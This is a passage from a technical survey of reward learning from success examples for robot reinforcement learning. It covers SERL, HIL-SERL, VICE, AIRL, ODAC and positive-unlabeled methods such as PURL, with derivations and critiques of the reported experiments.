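SERL and HIL-SERL made this pipeline practical on physical arms, with substantial help from human guidance. Luo and colleagues tested SERL on three tasks and used classifiers for two of them, routing a cable into a clip and moving an object between bins. The bin task used two policies, one to move the object and one to put it back, each with its own reward. For the third task, inserting a component into a circuit board, they wrote the reward by hand based on the gripper's position.

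The policies succeeded in all 100 trials on each of the three tasks. Training took 20 minutes for the circuit board, 31 for the cable and 105 for the two bin policies together. The classifiers were therefore good enough for their tasks, but the hand-written reward did equally well on the task that used it, so the results don't show that a classifier is better.

Each task also started with 20 demonstrations. Half of every training batch came from the demonstrations and half from the robot's own experience, so the agent had examples of the solution from the beginning. SERL did much better than policies that copied 100 expert demonstrations. Its success rate was 1.7 times as high on the bins, 5 times as high on the cable and 10 times as high on the circuit board.

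HIL-SERL applies the method to harder tasks, such as inserting computer memory, fitting a timing belt with two arms and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. For each task, an operator steers the robot through about ten attempts and collects roughly 200 positive and 1,000 negative images, which takes around five minutes. The operator then checks the classifier for false positives and false negatives, and may add more images of those cases to the training set. The finished classifiers generally exceed 95% accuracy on evaluation data. If that data has the same ratio of positive to negative images, a classifier that always predicted failure would be 83% accurate.

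These success examples still require demonstration effort, since the operator has to complete the task to obtain them. The classifier replaces the reward formula, except that tasks involving grasping also have a small hand-written penalty for using the gripper, to discourage needless opening and closing.

After training the classifier, the operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations and watches the robot learn, taking over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or is heading toward a bad state. The corrections go into both the demonstration buffer and the robot's own replay buffer. The operator intervenes often at first and less as the policy improves. Luo and colleagues advise against repeatedly steering the robot all the way to success, because this makes the value function too optimistic and can destabilise training.

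HIL-SERL succeeded in every evaluation trial, with 10 trials for assembling a whole shelf and 100 for each other task. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the timing belt took 6. Imitation policies had an average success rate of 49.7%, although on most tasks they learned from about as many demonstrations and corrections as HIL-SERL did. Learning from a reward evidently raised success rates well above what imitation alone achieved.

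The researchers also removed the human data from three tasks, with these success rates:

| Human data | Memory insertion | Dashboard assembly | Object flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Full HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without human data, the agent learned none of the three tasks. Even with 200 demonstrations, it failed at dashboard assembly, in which two arms have to lift a part and align several pins at once. Corrections mattered less for flipping an object in a pan, a fast movement that a person can hardly correct midway.

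*PAKT*, from NVIDIA, builds on HIL-SERL and puts more effort into the classifier's data. Each of its four insertion tasks has about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative images. The operator steers the robot and holds down a button while the task is solved, which labels those frames positive and all others negative. The operator deliberately includes failures that look like successes, such as a memory module that is only partly inserted, sits unevenly or touches the wrong slot. These images cover states that the policy is likely to visit on its way to the goal.

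The classifier uses ResNet-10, a small image network trained beforehand on a large collection of photographs. The developers keep this network frozen and train only a few layers on top of it for 100 optimisation steps, then freeze those layers too before reinforcement learning begins. If the training batches keep the ratio of two negatives to each positive, an ideal classifier exceeds the 0.85 threshold only when a state is more than 11 times as common among the positives as among the negatives.

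PAKT reached success rates of 98% to 100% on the four tasks. In its developers' tests on the same tasks, HIL-SERL reached 100% on a peg, 88% on memory insertion, 99% on a test fixture and 85% on a power connector called a busbar. A hybrid with PAKT's motion controller and HIL-SERL's 3D mouse scored 99% on memory insertion and 98% on the busbar, so most of the improvement came from the controller. Replacing the mouse with hand guidance then cut interventions by 34% to 64%, with little change in final success. One trained operator did all the teaching, and only memory insertion had repeated training runs, so the busbar result could partly be luck. All three versions used the same classifier design, so HIL-SERL's lower scores on two tasks are not evidence of a fault in its reward.

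## Classifiers retrained against the policy's own states

*End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) describes a robot arm that had to push a green object onto a red marker, with a frozen classifier as its reward. The arm learned to move in a peculiar way that was absent from the classifier's negative examples, and the classifier returned a success probability of 1.0 although the object was not on the marker.

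VICE, Fu and colleagues' method, deals with such errors by continuing to train the classifier. It collects the states the current policy visits, adds them to the negatives, retrains the classifier and then improves the policy against the new version. The user supplies only examples of success. VICE combines a theory that treats rewards as probabilities with a procedure for learning those probabilities from examples.

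### Rewards as probabilities of an event

A reward is ordinarily just a number that a designer chose. Fu and colleagues define it as the logarithm of the probability that an event happens:

$$r(s_t,a_t) = \log p(e_t=1 \mid s_t,a_t)$$

These rewards can't be positive, but a designer can shift any bounded reward so that its maximum is 0.

Choosing actions then becomes a problem of inferring which actions the agent probably took, given that the event happened. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the episode to compute $e^{Q(s,a)}$, the chance of success after each action. The average of that chance over randomly chosen actions is $e^{V(s)}$. By Bayes' rule, the policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. If two actions lead to success with chances of 0.6 and 0.2, the agent takes the first 75% of the time and the second 25%. This is a form of maximum entropy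 reinforcement learning, in which the agent earns a bonus for keeping its actions varied.

The user also has to decide when the event should happen, choosing from three options that Fu and colleagues call queries. ALL requires the event at every step, which suits balancing on a unicycle or avoiding collisions. AT requires it at one chosen step, which suits tasks that need a certain position at the end of an episode. ANY requires it at least once, which suits most tasks with a goal.

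For ALL, the recursion is

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \log p(e_t=1 \mid s_t,a_t) + \log \mathbb{E}_{s_{t+1}}\big[e^{V(s_{t+1})}\big]$$

and for ANY it is

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \log\Big(p(e_t=1 \mid s_t,a_t) + p(e_t=0 \mid s_t,a_t)\;\mathbb{E}_{s_{t+1}}\big[e^{V(s_{t+1})}\big]\Big)$$

AT uses the same recursion as ALL, except that the first term appears only at the chosen step.

Under ALL, a single bad step makes the whole score low. Under ANY, the future matters only if the event has not happened yet, so one very good step is enough for a high score. For example, a steady plan might give the event a 0.5 chance at each of three steps, while another plan gives it chances of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.95. The steady plan scores 0.125 under ALL, against 0.0095 for the other. Under ANY, the steady plan scores 0.875 and the other 0.96, so the ranking reverses.

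These formulas treat the events at different steps as independent once the states are known, which can go wrong when the uncertainty is about something that isn't changing. If the gripper hides the top of the drawer and the estimated chance of success is 0.5 at each step, an arm that stays still for ten steps gets an ANY score of $1 - 0.5^{10} = 0.999$.

Randomness in the environment causes another difficulty. Among trajectories that succeeded, chance events tended to go well, so an agent that conditions on success will count on good luck. Fu and colleagues consider the resulting behaviour too risk-seeking. They use a variational approximation, which keeps the environment's randomness at its true frequencies and varies only the policy. For ALL, the objective becomes

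$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \log p(e_t=1 \mid s_t,a_t) + H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\Big]$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how varied its actions are.

With this correction, the objective averages log probabilities, so it can favour a policy that succeeds less often, as DisCo RL's objective can.

Fu and colleagues tested the queries on Lobber, a simulated arm that throws a block towards a goal. They wrote the event probability by hand so that it decreased as the block got farther from the goal, and ran five trials. The average distance was nearly the same for both queries, 0.61 for ANY and 0.59 for ALL. The minimum distance was 0.25 for ANY and 0.36 for ALL, which fits the theory, since ANY rewards getting very close once. This evidence is weak because the reported spread was about 0.2 for each minimum. They report a similar contrast for HalfCheetah, a simulated running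 robot, but its minimum distance under ALL is larger than its average distance, so at least one of those figures is probably wrong.

### From imitating an expert to recognising an outcome

The second part of VICE learns the event probability from success examples. It uses a procedure from adversarial imitation learning, where a classifier called the discriminator separates an expert's behaviour from the agent's.

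*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, an early and influential version. Earlier methods inferred the expert's reward and then ran reinforcement learning on it. Ho and Ermon proved that these two steps together amount to finding a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's, and GAIL matches the two measures directly. It alternates between training the discriminator to tell the policy's state-action pairs from the expert's and moving the policy towards pairs that look like the expert's. If the discriminator is ideal, the policy minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence (another measure of the difference between distributions) between the two occupancy measures, plus an optional entropy term.

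GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance on the harder physics tasks, even with few demonstrations. But it needed about as much interaction with the environment as the researchers had used to train the expert on the true reward.

Once the agent matches the expert perfectly, GAIL's discriminator returns 0.5 everywhere and no longer contains any information about the task. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a reward that someone could reuse afterwards. Their method, AIRL, gives the discriminator a fixed form:

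$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

The agent knows its own policy, so the algorithm can fill in $\pi(a \mid s)$ and has to learn only $f$. The log-odds then separate into two parts:

$$\log D(s,a) - \log(1-D(s,a)) = f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The first part acts as the reward and the second supplies the entropy bonus. When the policy matches the expert perfectly, $D$ is still 0.5, but $f$ equals the logarithm of the expert's policy, so $f$ retains information about which actions are good.

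To test whether a learned reward would transfer, Fu, Luo and Levine used AIRL to learn one from a simulated four-legged "ant" running forwards, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. On the altered body, a new policy trained on the learned reward scored 130 when that reward depended only on the state. A policy trained on the true reward scored 316, and the original GAIL policy scored −59.

Other methods require less from the expert. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) matches transitions between states, so it does not need the expert's actions. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) matches states alone. In its experiments, simulated arms learned to push objects without demonstrations, using state distributions that the researchers wrote by hand.

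VICE takes AIRL's discriminator and replaces the expert's behaviour with outcomes:

$$D_\theta(s,a) = \frac{p_\theta(s,a)}{p_\theta(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the learned event model, with parameters $\theta$. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and collect its states and actions.
2. Train the discriminator with the success examples as positives and the collected data as negatives.
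3. Update the policy with the log-odds, $\log p_\theta(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$, as the reward, under the chosen query.

Fitting $p_\theta$ by maximum likelihood raises it at the success examples and lowers it at samples from the model itself, because probabilities must sum to 1. Drawing those samples directly is difficult, so the policy produces approximate ones, which serve as the negatives.

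In this framework, ordinary imitation is the ALL case, where the event happens at every step of an expert's behaviour, so the data have to cover whole demonstrations. Under AT or ANY, the user needs to show only the moment when the event happens.

When the positives are successful outcomes, however, the policy usually can't match them perfectly. An agent can in principle reproduce the expert's demonstrations, because some policy produced them, but hardly any task allows a policy to spend all its time in success states. If the negatives include the whole trajectory, as they do in VICE's published algorithm, the policy's samples can't become indistinguishable from the user's examples, although Singh writes that the alternation continues until they do. The derivation for ANY would compare the examples only with the first state in which the event happens, but the agent never observes the event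 and so can't identify that state with certainty.

The discriminator also needs an action for each success example, since $\pi(a \mid s)$ appears in its denominator, but a photograph of an open drawer doesn't include one. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* adapts VICE to off-policy learning and samples the missing action from the current policy.

### How the reward for one state changes

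A plain state classifier, without AIRL's special form, makes the effect of retraining easier to see. *Braxlines* (2021), a software toolkit for training agents without hand-written rewards, gives its log-odds as

$$r(s) = \log \rho_{\text{target}}(s) - \log \rho_\pi(s)$$

where $\rho_{\text{target}}$ is the density of the desired states and $\rho_\pi$ is the density of the policy's states. Let the success density of one state be 0.2. As the policy learns to visit that state, an ideal classifier with balanced classes gives these values:

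| Policy density | Classifier output $D$ | Reward (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.91 | 2.30 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.33 | −0.69 |

This change in reward protects against false successes. The odd arm movement in Singh's example might start with a score of $D = 0.99$, and therefore a reward of 4.6, because of how the network extrapolates. Once the policy adopts the movement, it appears many times among the negatives and never among the positives. Retraining then pushes $D$ towards 0, so the agent is no longer rewarded for repeating the movement.

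Developers can also try to cover failures in the training data in advance. *Physical AI* describes RoboReward, a reward model trained on natural failures, constructed negatives and examples of partial progress from robot video. It outperformed larger vision-language models on short tasks, which the survey cites as evidence that coverage of failures matters as well as model size.

Real successes lose reward in the same way. If the state in the table is a properly open drawer, its reward falls from 2.30 to −0.69 as the agent gets better at opening it. The classifier learns from how often the state appears among the success examples and among the policy's visited states, and it counts every visit as a negative, whether or not the task was solved. Later methods address this by treating visited states as unlabeled rather than negative.

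An agent can still pursue the task as its reward fades, because its choice depends on how the state's reward compares with the alternatives. A closed drawer with a success density of 0.001 and a policy density of 0.1 has a reward of −4.61, so the open drawer is still better by 3.9 points. The agent is more likely to abandon the task when a mediocre state appears occasionally among the success examples and rarely in the policy's data. With densities of 0.002 and 0.001, such a state has a reward of 0.69, which is higher than that of the frequently visited open drawer.

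Averaged over the policy's own states, this reward equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi \,\|\, \rho_{\text{target}})$, so maximizing it trains the policy to match the distribution of success examples. If two kinds of success each have a density of 0.2 among the examples and the agent visits them with densities of 0.4 and 0.02, the reward for the neglected kind is about 3 higher. This is the same incentive to visit neglected successes that Eysenbach and colleagues proposed for RCE. Because the reward changes during training, progress is also harder to monitor. A falling return may mean that the policy is getting worse or that it is succeeding more often.

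AIRL's special form doesn't remove the fading. *f-IRL* (2020), a study of imitation by matching state distributions, sets AIRL's discriminator equal to the ideal classifier. With success examples in place of expert data, solving that equation for $f$ gives

$$e^{f(s,a)} = \frac{\rho_{\text{target}}(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s)}$$

The policy's choice of action cancels, but its visits to the state remain in the denominator. The learned event model's output can therefore fall at a real success just because the agent goes there often. Fu and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in their appendix. Their justification for the discriminator ignores changes in how often the policy visits each state, so the negatives are not the unbiased samples the theory requires.

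Like VICE, *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) alternates between improving the policy and retraining a discriminator on new data. It also presents a proof that a policy which maximises the resulting dense reward maximises the original outcome reward. VICE has no comparable result, and it starts from success examples alone, so it has no outcome reward on which to base one.

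### The Maze, Ant and Pusher experiments

Fu and colleagues tested VICE on three simulated tasks:

- **Maze:** a point moves through a small maze to a goal. The agent sees overhead images of 64 by 64 pixels and has 1,000 success states.
- **Ant:** a four-legged robot crawls to a goal 3 metres from its starting position. The agent receives joint angles and coordinates and has 500 success states.
- **Pusher:** a seven-jointed arm pushes a cylinder to a goal. The agent receives images as well as joint angles and velocities, and has 10,000 success states.

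The experiment compared VICE with two other agents. One got its reward from a frozen classifier whose negatives came from a random policy. The other received the true binary reward, which was 1 inside a region around the goal and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the average final distance to the goal over five trials (lower is better), with the reported spread in parentheses.

| Task and query | VICE | Frozen classifier | True binary reward |
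|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, ALL | 0.20 (0.19) | 0.35 (0.29) | 0.11 (0.01) |
| Maze, ANY | 0.23 (0.15) | 0.37 (0.21) | 0.11 (0.01) |
| Ant, ALL | 0.64 (0.32) | 2.71 (0.75) | 1.61 (1.35) |
| Ant, ANY | 0.62 (0.55) | 3.93 (1.56) | 1.01 (1.55) |
| Pusher, ALL | 0.09 (0.01) | 0.25 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.03) |
| Pusher, ANY | 0.11 (0.01) | 0.25 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.03) |

Retraining clearly helped on Ant and Pusher, where the frozen classifier failed. Under ANY, the ant with the frozen classifier finished farther from the goal on average than it had started. On Maze, the gap between VICE and the frozen classifier is smaller than the spread of either, so five trials are too few to tell which is better. The true reward outperformed both on Maze, which is small enough for an agent to reach the goal by chance and learn from that.

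The choice of query made little difference to VICE, with final results for ALL and ANY within 0.03 of each other on every task. The evidence that the choice matters therefore comes mainly from the tests with hand-written probabilities.

VICE also used a lot of data. Its updates were on-policy, and training on Ant and Pusher took 1,000 rounds of 10,000 samples each, or about 10 million steps. That would take 28 days of continuous movement at the speed of the physical arm that Ablett and colleagues used. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* adds that VICE usually needed around 50,000 success examples for image observations, because it has no other source of positives and can overfit a small set.

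### Why VICE beat the true reward

VICE's advantage over the true reward on Ant and Pusher is surprising, because the true reward is exactly what the researchers wanted. Fu and colleagues attribute it to a shaping effect in the learned reward. On Pusher, they compared VICE with a reward that an engineer had shaped by hand:

$$r = -0.2\,\|x_{\text{block}} - x_{\text{arm}}\| - \|x_{\text{block}} - x_{\text{goal}}\|$$

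VICE performed about as well, although this formula requires the block's position and VICE had to work from images.

The VICE paper's description of its supervision as much weaker than the true reward is debatable, because each gives the agent information that the other lacks. An agent with the true reward learns nothing about the goal until it first gets there, while VICE starts with up to 10,000 examples of what the goal looks like. On a task where random movement rarely succeeds, the examples may be more useful.

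The success examples alone can't explain the result, since the frozen classifier had them too and still failed. Retraining could help in at least two ways. It removes false successes, and it lowers the reward for places the agent already visits often, which pushes the agent to try others. The experiments don't separate these effects from any effect of the network's smooth output. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* later reported that neural classifiers tend to produce a hard boundary, similar to a sparse reward. Its method therefore trains the classifier on blends of pairs of images and their labels, to make the reward rise more gradually.

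"Shaping" also has a stricter meaning. Fu, Luo and Levine explain that adding a term of the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to a reward, for any function $\Phi$ of the state, leaves the best policy unchanged. Without knowledge of how the environment works, these are the only additions guaranteed to preserve the best policy. AIRL includes such a term explicitly. Nobody has shown that VICE's reward differs from the true one by such a term, so calling it shaped only describes the learning speed and final distance observed on these tasks and doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

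### Reaching an outcome at an unknown time

In *Outcome-Driven Reinforcement Learning via Variational Inference*, Rudner, Pong and colleagues (2021) keep control as inference but remove the classifier. The user specifies one desired state $g$, and the agent infers which actions lead there without knowing when it will arrive. They point out that VICE handled the unknown arrival time only with on-policy data, and derive an off-policy algorithm, ODAC.

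ODAC learns a model of the environment, $p_d$, which predicts the next state. At each step it also estimates the probability $q_1$ that the next state is the arrival, and $q_0 = 1 - q_1$ that the agent still has farther to go. The recursion is

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = q_1 \log p_d(g \mid s_t,a_t) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) + q_0\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1})\big]$$

The first term rewards actions that make $g$ a likely next state. The second keeps the estimated arrival time close to a prior assumption, which in the experiments was a 1% chance of arrival per step. In the third term, $q_0$ takes the place of the discount factor, but it changes with the situation. Its best value is

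$$q_0 = \sigma\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big] - \log p_d(g \mid s_t,a_t) + \log\tfrac{0.99}{0.01}\Big)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. If the immediate log-likelihood of reaching $g$ equals the expected future value, $q_0$ is 0.99. If it is 4.6 higher, $q_0$ falls to 0.5, and the immediate term counts as much as the future. The researchers also saw $q_0$ drop when the agent reached a state from which it could not recover, which in effect ended the episode.

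On six simulated tasks, including controlling an ant, pushing objects and turning a faucet, ODAC generally learned faster than earlier goal-reaching methods and finished closer to the goal. Learning from a hand-written reward was slightly faster on a simple 2D navigation task. The comparisons did not include VICE, so they don't show whether ODAC or VICE works better.

Rudner and colleagues then removed parts of the method. The numbers below are the final distance to the goal as a percentage of the starting distance, averaged over four runs.

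| Task | Full ODAC | Crude fixed model | Fixed discount | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D navigation | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Ant | 9 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Fetch (pushing an object) | 19 | 15 | 53 | 66 |
| Faucet | 13 | 15 | 37 | 38 |

The crude model assumes that the next state follows a Laplace distribution of fixed width, centred on the current state. The logarithm of that density at the goal is a constant minus the scaled distance between the current state and the goal, summed over the coordinates. The reward derived from this model is therefore an ordinary distance reward of the kind engineers write by hand, and it did about as well as the learned model. On Fetch and Faucet, most of the benefit came from the variable discount.

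This also limits where the crude model can replace success examples. Distance measures progress reasonably well when the goal consists of positions and joint angles, as in the ant and pushing tasks. With camera images, a shadow or a moving arm may change the pixel values more than opening a drawer does.

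## Treating visited states as unlabeled rather than failed

Because VICE labels every state the agent visits as a failure, more of its negative labels are wrong as the policy improves.

Positive-unlabeled learning is a branch of supervised learning in which one dataset contains only positives and the other is an unlabeled mix of positives and negatives. Xu and Denil (2019) brought it to reinforcement learning in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, with a method called PURL. The visited states remain unlabeled, but the classifier's loss accounts for roughly how many of them are successes.

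### Estimating the loss on failures without labelled failures

Let $\eta$ be the class prior, the share of the replay buffer that we assume to be successes. For any set of states $X$, let $R^1(X)$ be the average of $-\log D(s)$, which is the loss if every state in $X$ has the label 1, and let $R^0(X)$ be the average of $-\log(1-D(s))$, the loss if every state has the label 0. If someone had sorted the buffer by hand, we could minimise

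$$R = \eta\,R^1(\text{successes}) + (1-\eta)\,R^0(\text{failures})$$

Nobody has sorted it, so we can't compute the second term directly. But the buffer is a mixture of the two groups, and its average loss is the weighted average of theirs:

$$R^0(\text{buffer}) = \eta\,R^0(\text{successes}) + (1-\eta)\,R^0(\text{failures})$$

Moving one term to the other side gives

$$(1-\eta)\,R^0(\text{failures}) = R^0(\text{buffer}) - \eta\,R^0(\text{successes})$$

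If the user's success examples come from the same distribution as the successes in the buffer, they can stand in for them. Every term is then computable:

$$R = \eta\,R^1(\text{examples}) + R^0(\text{buffer}) - \eta\,R^0(\text{examples})$$

The middle term computes the loss as if every state in the buffer were a failure, and the last term subtracts the part of that loss that comes from successes. Suppose 30% of the buffer is successful, and the classifier returns 0.8 for successes and 0.1 for failures. The middle term is $0.3(1.61) + 0.7(0.105) = 0.557$, and the last term subtracts $0.3(1.61) = 0.483$. The remaining 0.074 is the loss from the failures alone.

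### What the ideal classifier returns

Let $p_S(s)$ be the frequency of a state among the success examples and $p_B(s)$ its frequency in the buffer. The loss for one state is

$$-\eta\,p_S(s)\log D(s) - \big[p_B(s) - \eta\,p_S(s)\big]\log(1-D(s))$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives $D(s) = \eta\,p_S(s)/p_B(s)$, as long as this is at most 1.

Suppose that images of successes and failures never look alike, and the true share of successes in the buffer is $\pi$ (here a number, not the policy). A success state then has $p_B = \pi p_S$, so its ideal output is $\eta/\pi$. If $\pi = 0.3$, the correct prior of $\eta = 0.3$ gives an output of 1. A prior of 0.1 gives 0.33, so the classifier classifies real successes as failures. A prior of 0.5 makes the bracket negative, and the loss falls without limit as $D$ approaches 1.

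Ordinary training on the same data, with equal weight on the examples and the buffer, gives $D = p_S/(p_S+p_B) = 1/(1+\pi)$, or 0.77. Positive-unlabeled learning gives real successes a higher score than this only if the prior $\eta$ is above 0.23. With $\eta = 0.1$, it does worse than ordinary training.

The ordinary classifier's odds are $p_S/p_B$, so the ideal positive-unlabeled output is $\eta$ times those odds. It ranks states in the same order and contains no extra information about which of them are successes. With unlimited data, we could get the same output by training the ordinary classifier and rescaling its odds. Any further advantage must come from how a large network learns from a limited number of examples.

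### When the estimate falls below zero

On average, the refund cancels the penalty on the buffer's successes. But because no two camera images are exactly alike, a large network can memorise the user's images, then return 0.99 for each of them and nearly 0 for everything in the buffer, including the open drawers. With $\eta = 0.3$, the penalty on the buffer is then about 0 and the refund is $0.3 \times 4.6 = 1.4$, so the estimated loss on failures is $-1.4$, even though a real loss can't be negative. Training still pushes the network further in this direction, because raising its output on the memorised images to 0.999 lowers the estimate to $-2.1$.

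Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, showed the effect on handwritten digits. They trained a network to separate even digits from odd ones, using 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled images. The estimated loss on the training data fell below zero. On new images, the loss started lower than that of a network trained on 100 even and 50 odd labeled digits, but ended higher.

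Their solution is to stop the estimate at zero:

$$\tilde R = \eta\,R^1(\text{examples}) + \max\big\{0,\; R^0(\text{buffer}) - \eta\,R^0(\text{examples})\big\}$$

With this change, the network had the lowest final loss of the three on new images. The new estimate is slightly too high on average, but Kiryo and colleagues prove that for any fixed classifier with some loss on the negatives, this bias shrinks exponentially as the amount of data grows.

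In practice, the algorithm processes small random batches. If the difference in the braces is below zero for a batch (or below a small tolerance, $-\beta$), the algorithm temporarily drops the rest of the loss and takes a step that increases the difference. This raises scores in the buffer and lowers them on the examples, which undoes some of the memorisation.

PURL uses this estimator with the replay buffer as the unlabeled set. (The logistic version printed in the paper appears to swap the two averages inside the maximum and uses losses with negative values. The formula above follows from the paper's general definition, with every loss positive.)

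The correction prevents the loss from running off to minus infinity, but it can't repair a prior that is too high. In the example with $\pi = 0.3$ and $\eta = 0.5$, let $D_+$ be the output on successes and $D_-$ the output on failures. The difference in the braces is

$$-0.7\log(1-D_-) + 0.2\log(1-D_+)$$

When $D_+ = 0.99$, this difference is zero or less for every $D_-$ up to 0.73. The corrected loss is the same whether failures score 0 or 0.73, and the step that raises a negative difference pushes their scores towards 0.73. This happens because the loss is set for a buffer in which half of the states are successes, when only 30% are, so the classifier scores some failures as successes.

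Kiryo and colleagues also tested priors set between 80% and 120% of the true value on four datasets. Setting the prior too low generally hurt results more than setting it too high, and on a set of small photographs, 120% of the true value worked best. They suggest that a higher prior moves training further from the version of the method that overfits. Their range is narrow for reinforcement learning, where the share of successes may start near zero and rise past one half.

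### PURL on walking, lifting and stacking

Xu and Denil tested PURL on three simulated tasks: making a two-legged figure walk, lifting a banana-shaped object with a robot arm, and stacking a red cube on a blue one. The classifiers saw only camera images, while the policies received positions and joint angles, so that any difference would come from the reward. The positive examples were the frames of 50 expert trajectories for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking. All results are averages over five trials.

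The main comparison was with GAIL, which treats the agent's data as negatives. Both methods used states without actions, took $-\log(1-D)$ as the reward and trained on randomly distorted images to make memorisation harder. The comparison also included a version of GAIL without the distortions.

All the methods reached near-expert performance at walking. At lifting, GAIL without distortions overfitted from the start and its policy did not learn. PURL learned faster than GAIL with distortions and ended with better performance, close to the expert's. At stacking, GAIL's classifier began to overfit after about 10 million steps. PURL did much better but fell short of the best possible performance.

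GAIL failed because its classifier memorised particular images. During the lifting task, Xu and Denil measured how often each classifier recognised success in the training demonstrations, in demonstrations it had never seen, in recorded failures and in the replay buffer. Both classifiers rejected the failures and accepted the training demonstrations, but GAIL's accepted fewer and fewer of the unseen demonstrations as training continued. PURL's accepted 100% of both sets of demonstrations. These results fit the calculation above, in which an ideal ordinary classifier would still have ranked successes over failures.

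As the policy improved, PURL also classified more of the buffer as successful, until the share roughly matched the prior of 0.5. Xu and Denil count this as correct behaviour, but the match is weak evidence that half the buffer was successful. The average of $\eta\,p_S/p_B$ over the buffer is always $\eta$, so an ideal classifier's average output would approach whatever prior the designer chose.

They then varied the prior on the lifting task. The classifier classified both unseen demonstrations and recorded failures as unsuccessful at low values, and both as successful at high values. At 0.5, it classified both correctly and the policy performed best. The $\eta/\pi$ example predicts this pattern, in which real successes lose their score when the prior is too low and failures gain one when it is too high.

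The best prior also differed between tasks: 0.25 for walking, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking. Xu and Denil chose these values by search, which is hard to reconcile with their claim to need no additional assumptions, because a search requires a way to tell which trained policy is better. A simulator can score policies with the true reward, but a user with only photographs of open drawers would have to watch the policies or build a separate test.

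### Different backgrounds and unreliable rewards

In another experiment, Xu and Denil changed the shape of the irrelevant objects on the table, from 5 cm cubes in the demonstrations to 4 by 4 by 8 cm blocks in the agent's environment. A classifier could then separate the demonstrations from the agent's experience perfectly without using any information about the banana. PURL still outperformed GAIL. A user's photographs may have the same problem if they show a different kitchen or lighting from the agent's.

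The limit at zero helps explain this result. If $\eta = 0.5$ and the classifier returns 0.99 for the examples, the subtracted term is 2.3. The average penalty on the buffer must be at least 2.3 to keep the difference from going negative, so the classifier can't reject everything that has blocks in the background. It can meet this requirement by scoring half of the buffer at 0.99, ideally the half where the arm has lifted the banana, but scoring every state at 0.90 would also meet it. As Xu and Denil acknowledge, the loss requires a certain share of positives, and which states those are depends on the network.

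Xu and Denil also used the same loss to keep an agent from exploiting a separate reward model. This model learns to predict reward from reward-labelled states, so it can make errors in unfamiliar ones. In one case, the arm dropped the banana but still received a high predicted reward because the gripper was outside the camera's view. To prevent this, they trained a second classifier with the reward-labelled states as positives and the buffer as the unlabeled set. They used the predicted reward where this classifier returned more than 0.5 and set the reward to zero elsewhere.

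With this guard, the lifting policy did about as well as one trained on the true reward. Taking the lowest prediction from several reward models, a common defence against such errors, worked less well. On stacking, a guard that treated the buffer as negative did equally well at first but then got worse. The same idea could protect a frozen success classifier from errors on states that appear in neither of its training sets. However, the reward labels in these experiments came from the simulator's true reward, and they carry more information than success examples do.

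### From demonstration frames to finished tasks

PURL uses whole demonstrations as positive examples. Most frames of a lifting demonstration show the arm on its way to the banana, so the classifier learns to reward states that look like part of a successful attempt, including intermediate ones. Success examples show only end states, so PURL's results on lifting and stacking don't show that an agent could learn those tasks from end states alone. Later comparisons that give PURL only success examples are better evidence on that question.

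The derivation of the loss carries over to success examples because it requires only positives and an unlabeled mixture of positives and negatives. Success examples also make it clearer what counts as positive. If the task is to open a drawer, an image of the open drawer belongs only to the positive class, whereas the first frame of a demonstration may be identical to that of a failed attempt.

The numerical values of $\eta$ don't carry over to success examples, where the relevant share is the share of buffer frames in which the task is already solved. This is much smaller than the share of successful attempts. Suppose a robot opens the drawer in half of its 400-step episodes, always at step 300, and holds it open until the end. Solved frames then make up 12.5% of the buffer. If each successful episode ends as soon as the drawer is open, they make up about 0.14%. Setting $\eta$ to 0.5 because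 it worked for lifting would push the classifier to label many failures as successes.

Such rare positives are also difficult to handle in ordinary classification. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) addresses problems in which the classes are very unequal and some hidden positives are hard to tell from negatives. It keeps the non-negative approach and looks for a loss function better suited to the imbalance.

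### A prior that changes during training

The share of positives is fixed in a standard positive-unlabeled problem, but in reinforcement learning it rises as the agent improves. Xu and Denil point out that the prior $\eta$ should rise with it, but they keep $\eta$ constant and leave the question to future work. The table gives the ideal output on a success state as the true share $\pi$ grows, for ordinary training and for three fixed priors. "Too high" means the prior exceeds the true share, so the loss has no minimum without the correction.

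| True share $\pi$ | Ordinary training | $\eta=0.1$ | $\eta=0.3$ | $\eta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | Too high | Too high | Too high |
| 0.10 | 0.91 | 1.00 | Too high | Too high |
| 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 1.00 | Too high |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.63 |

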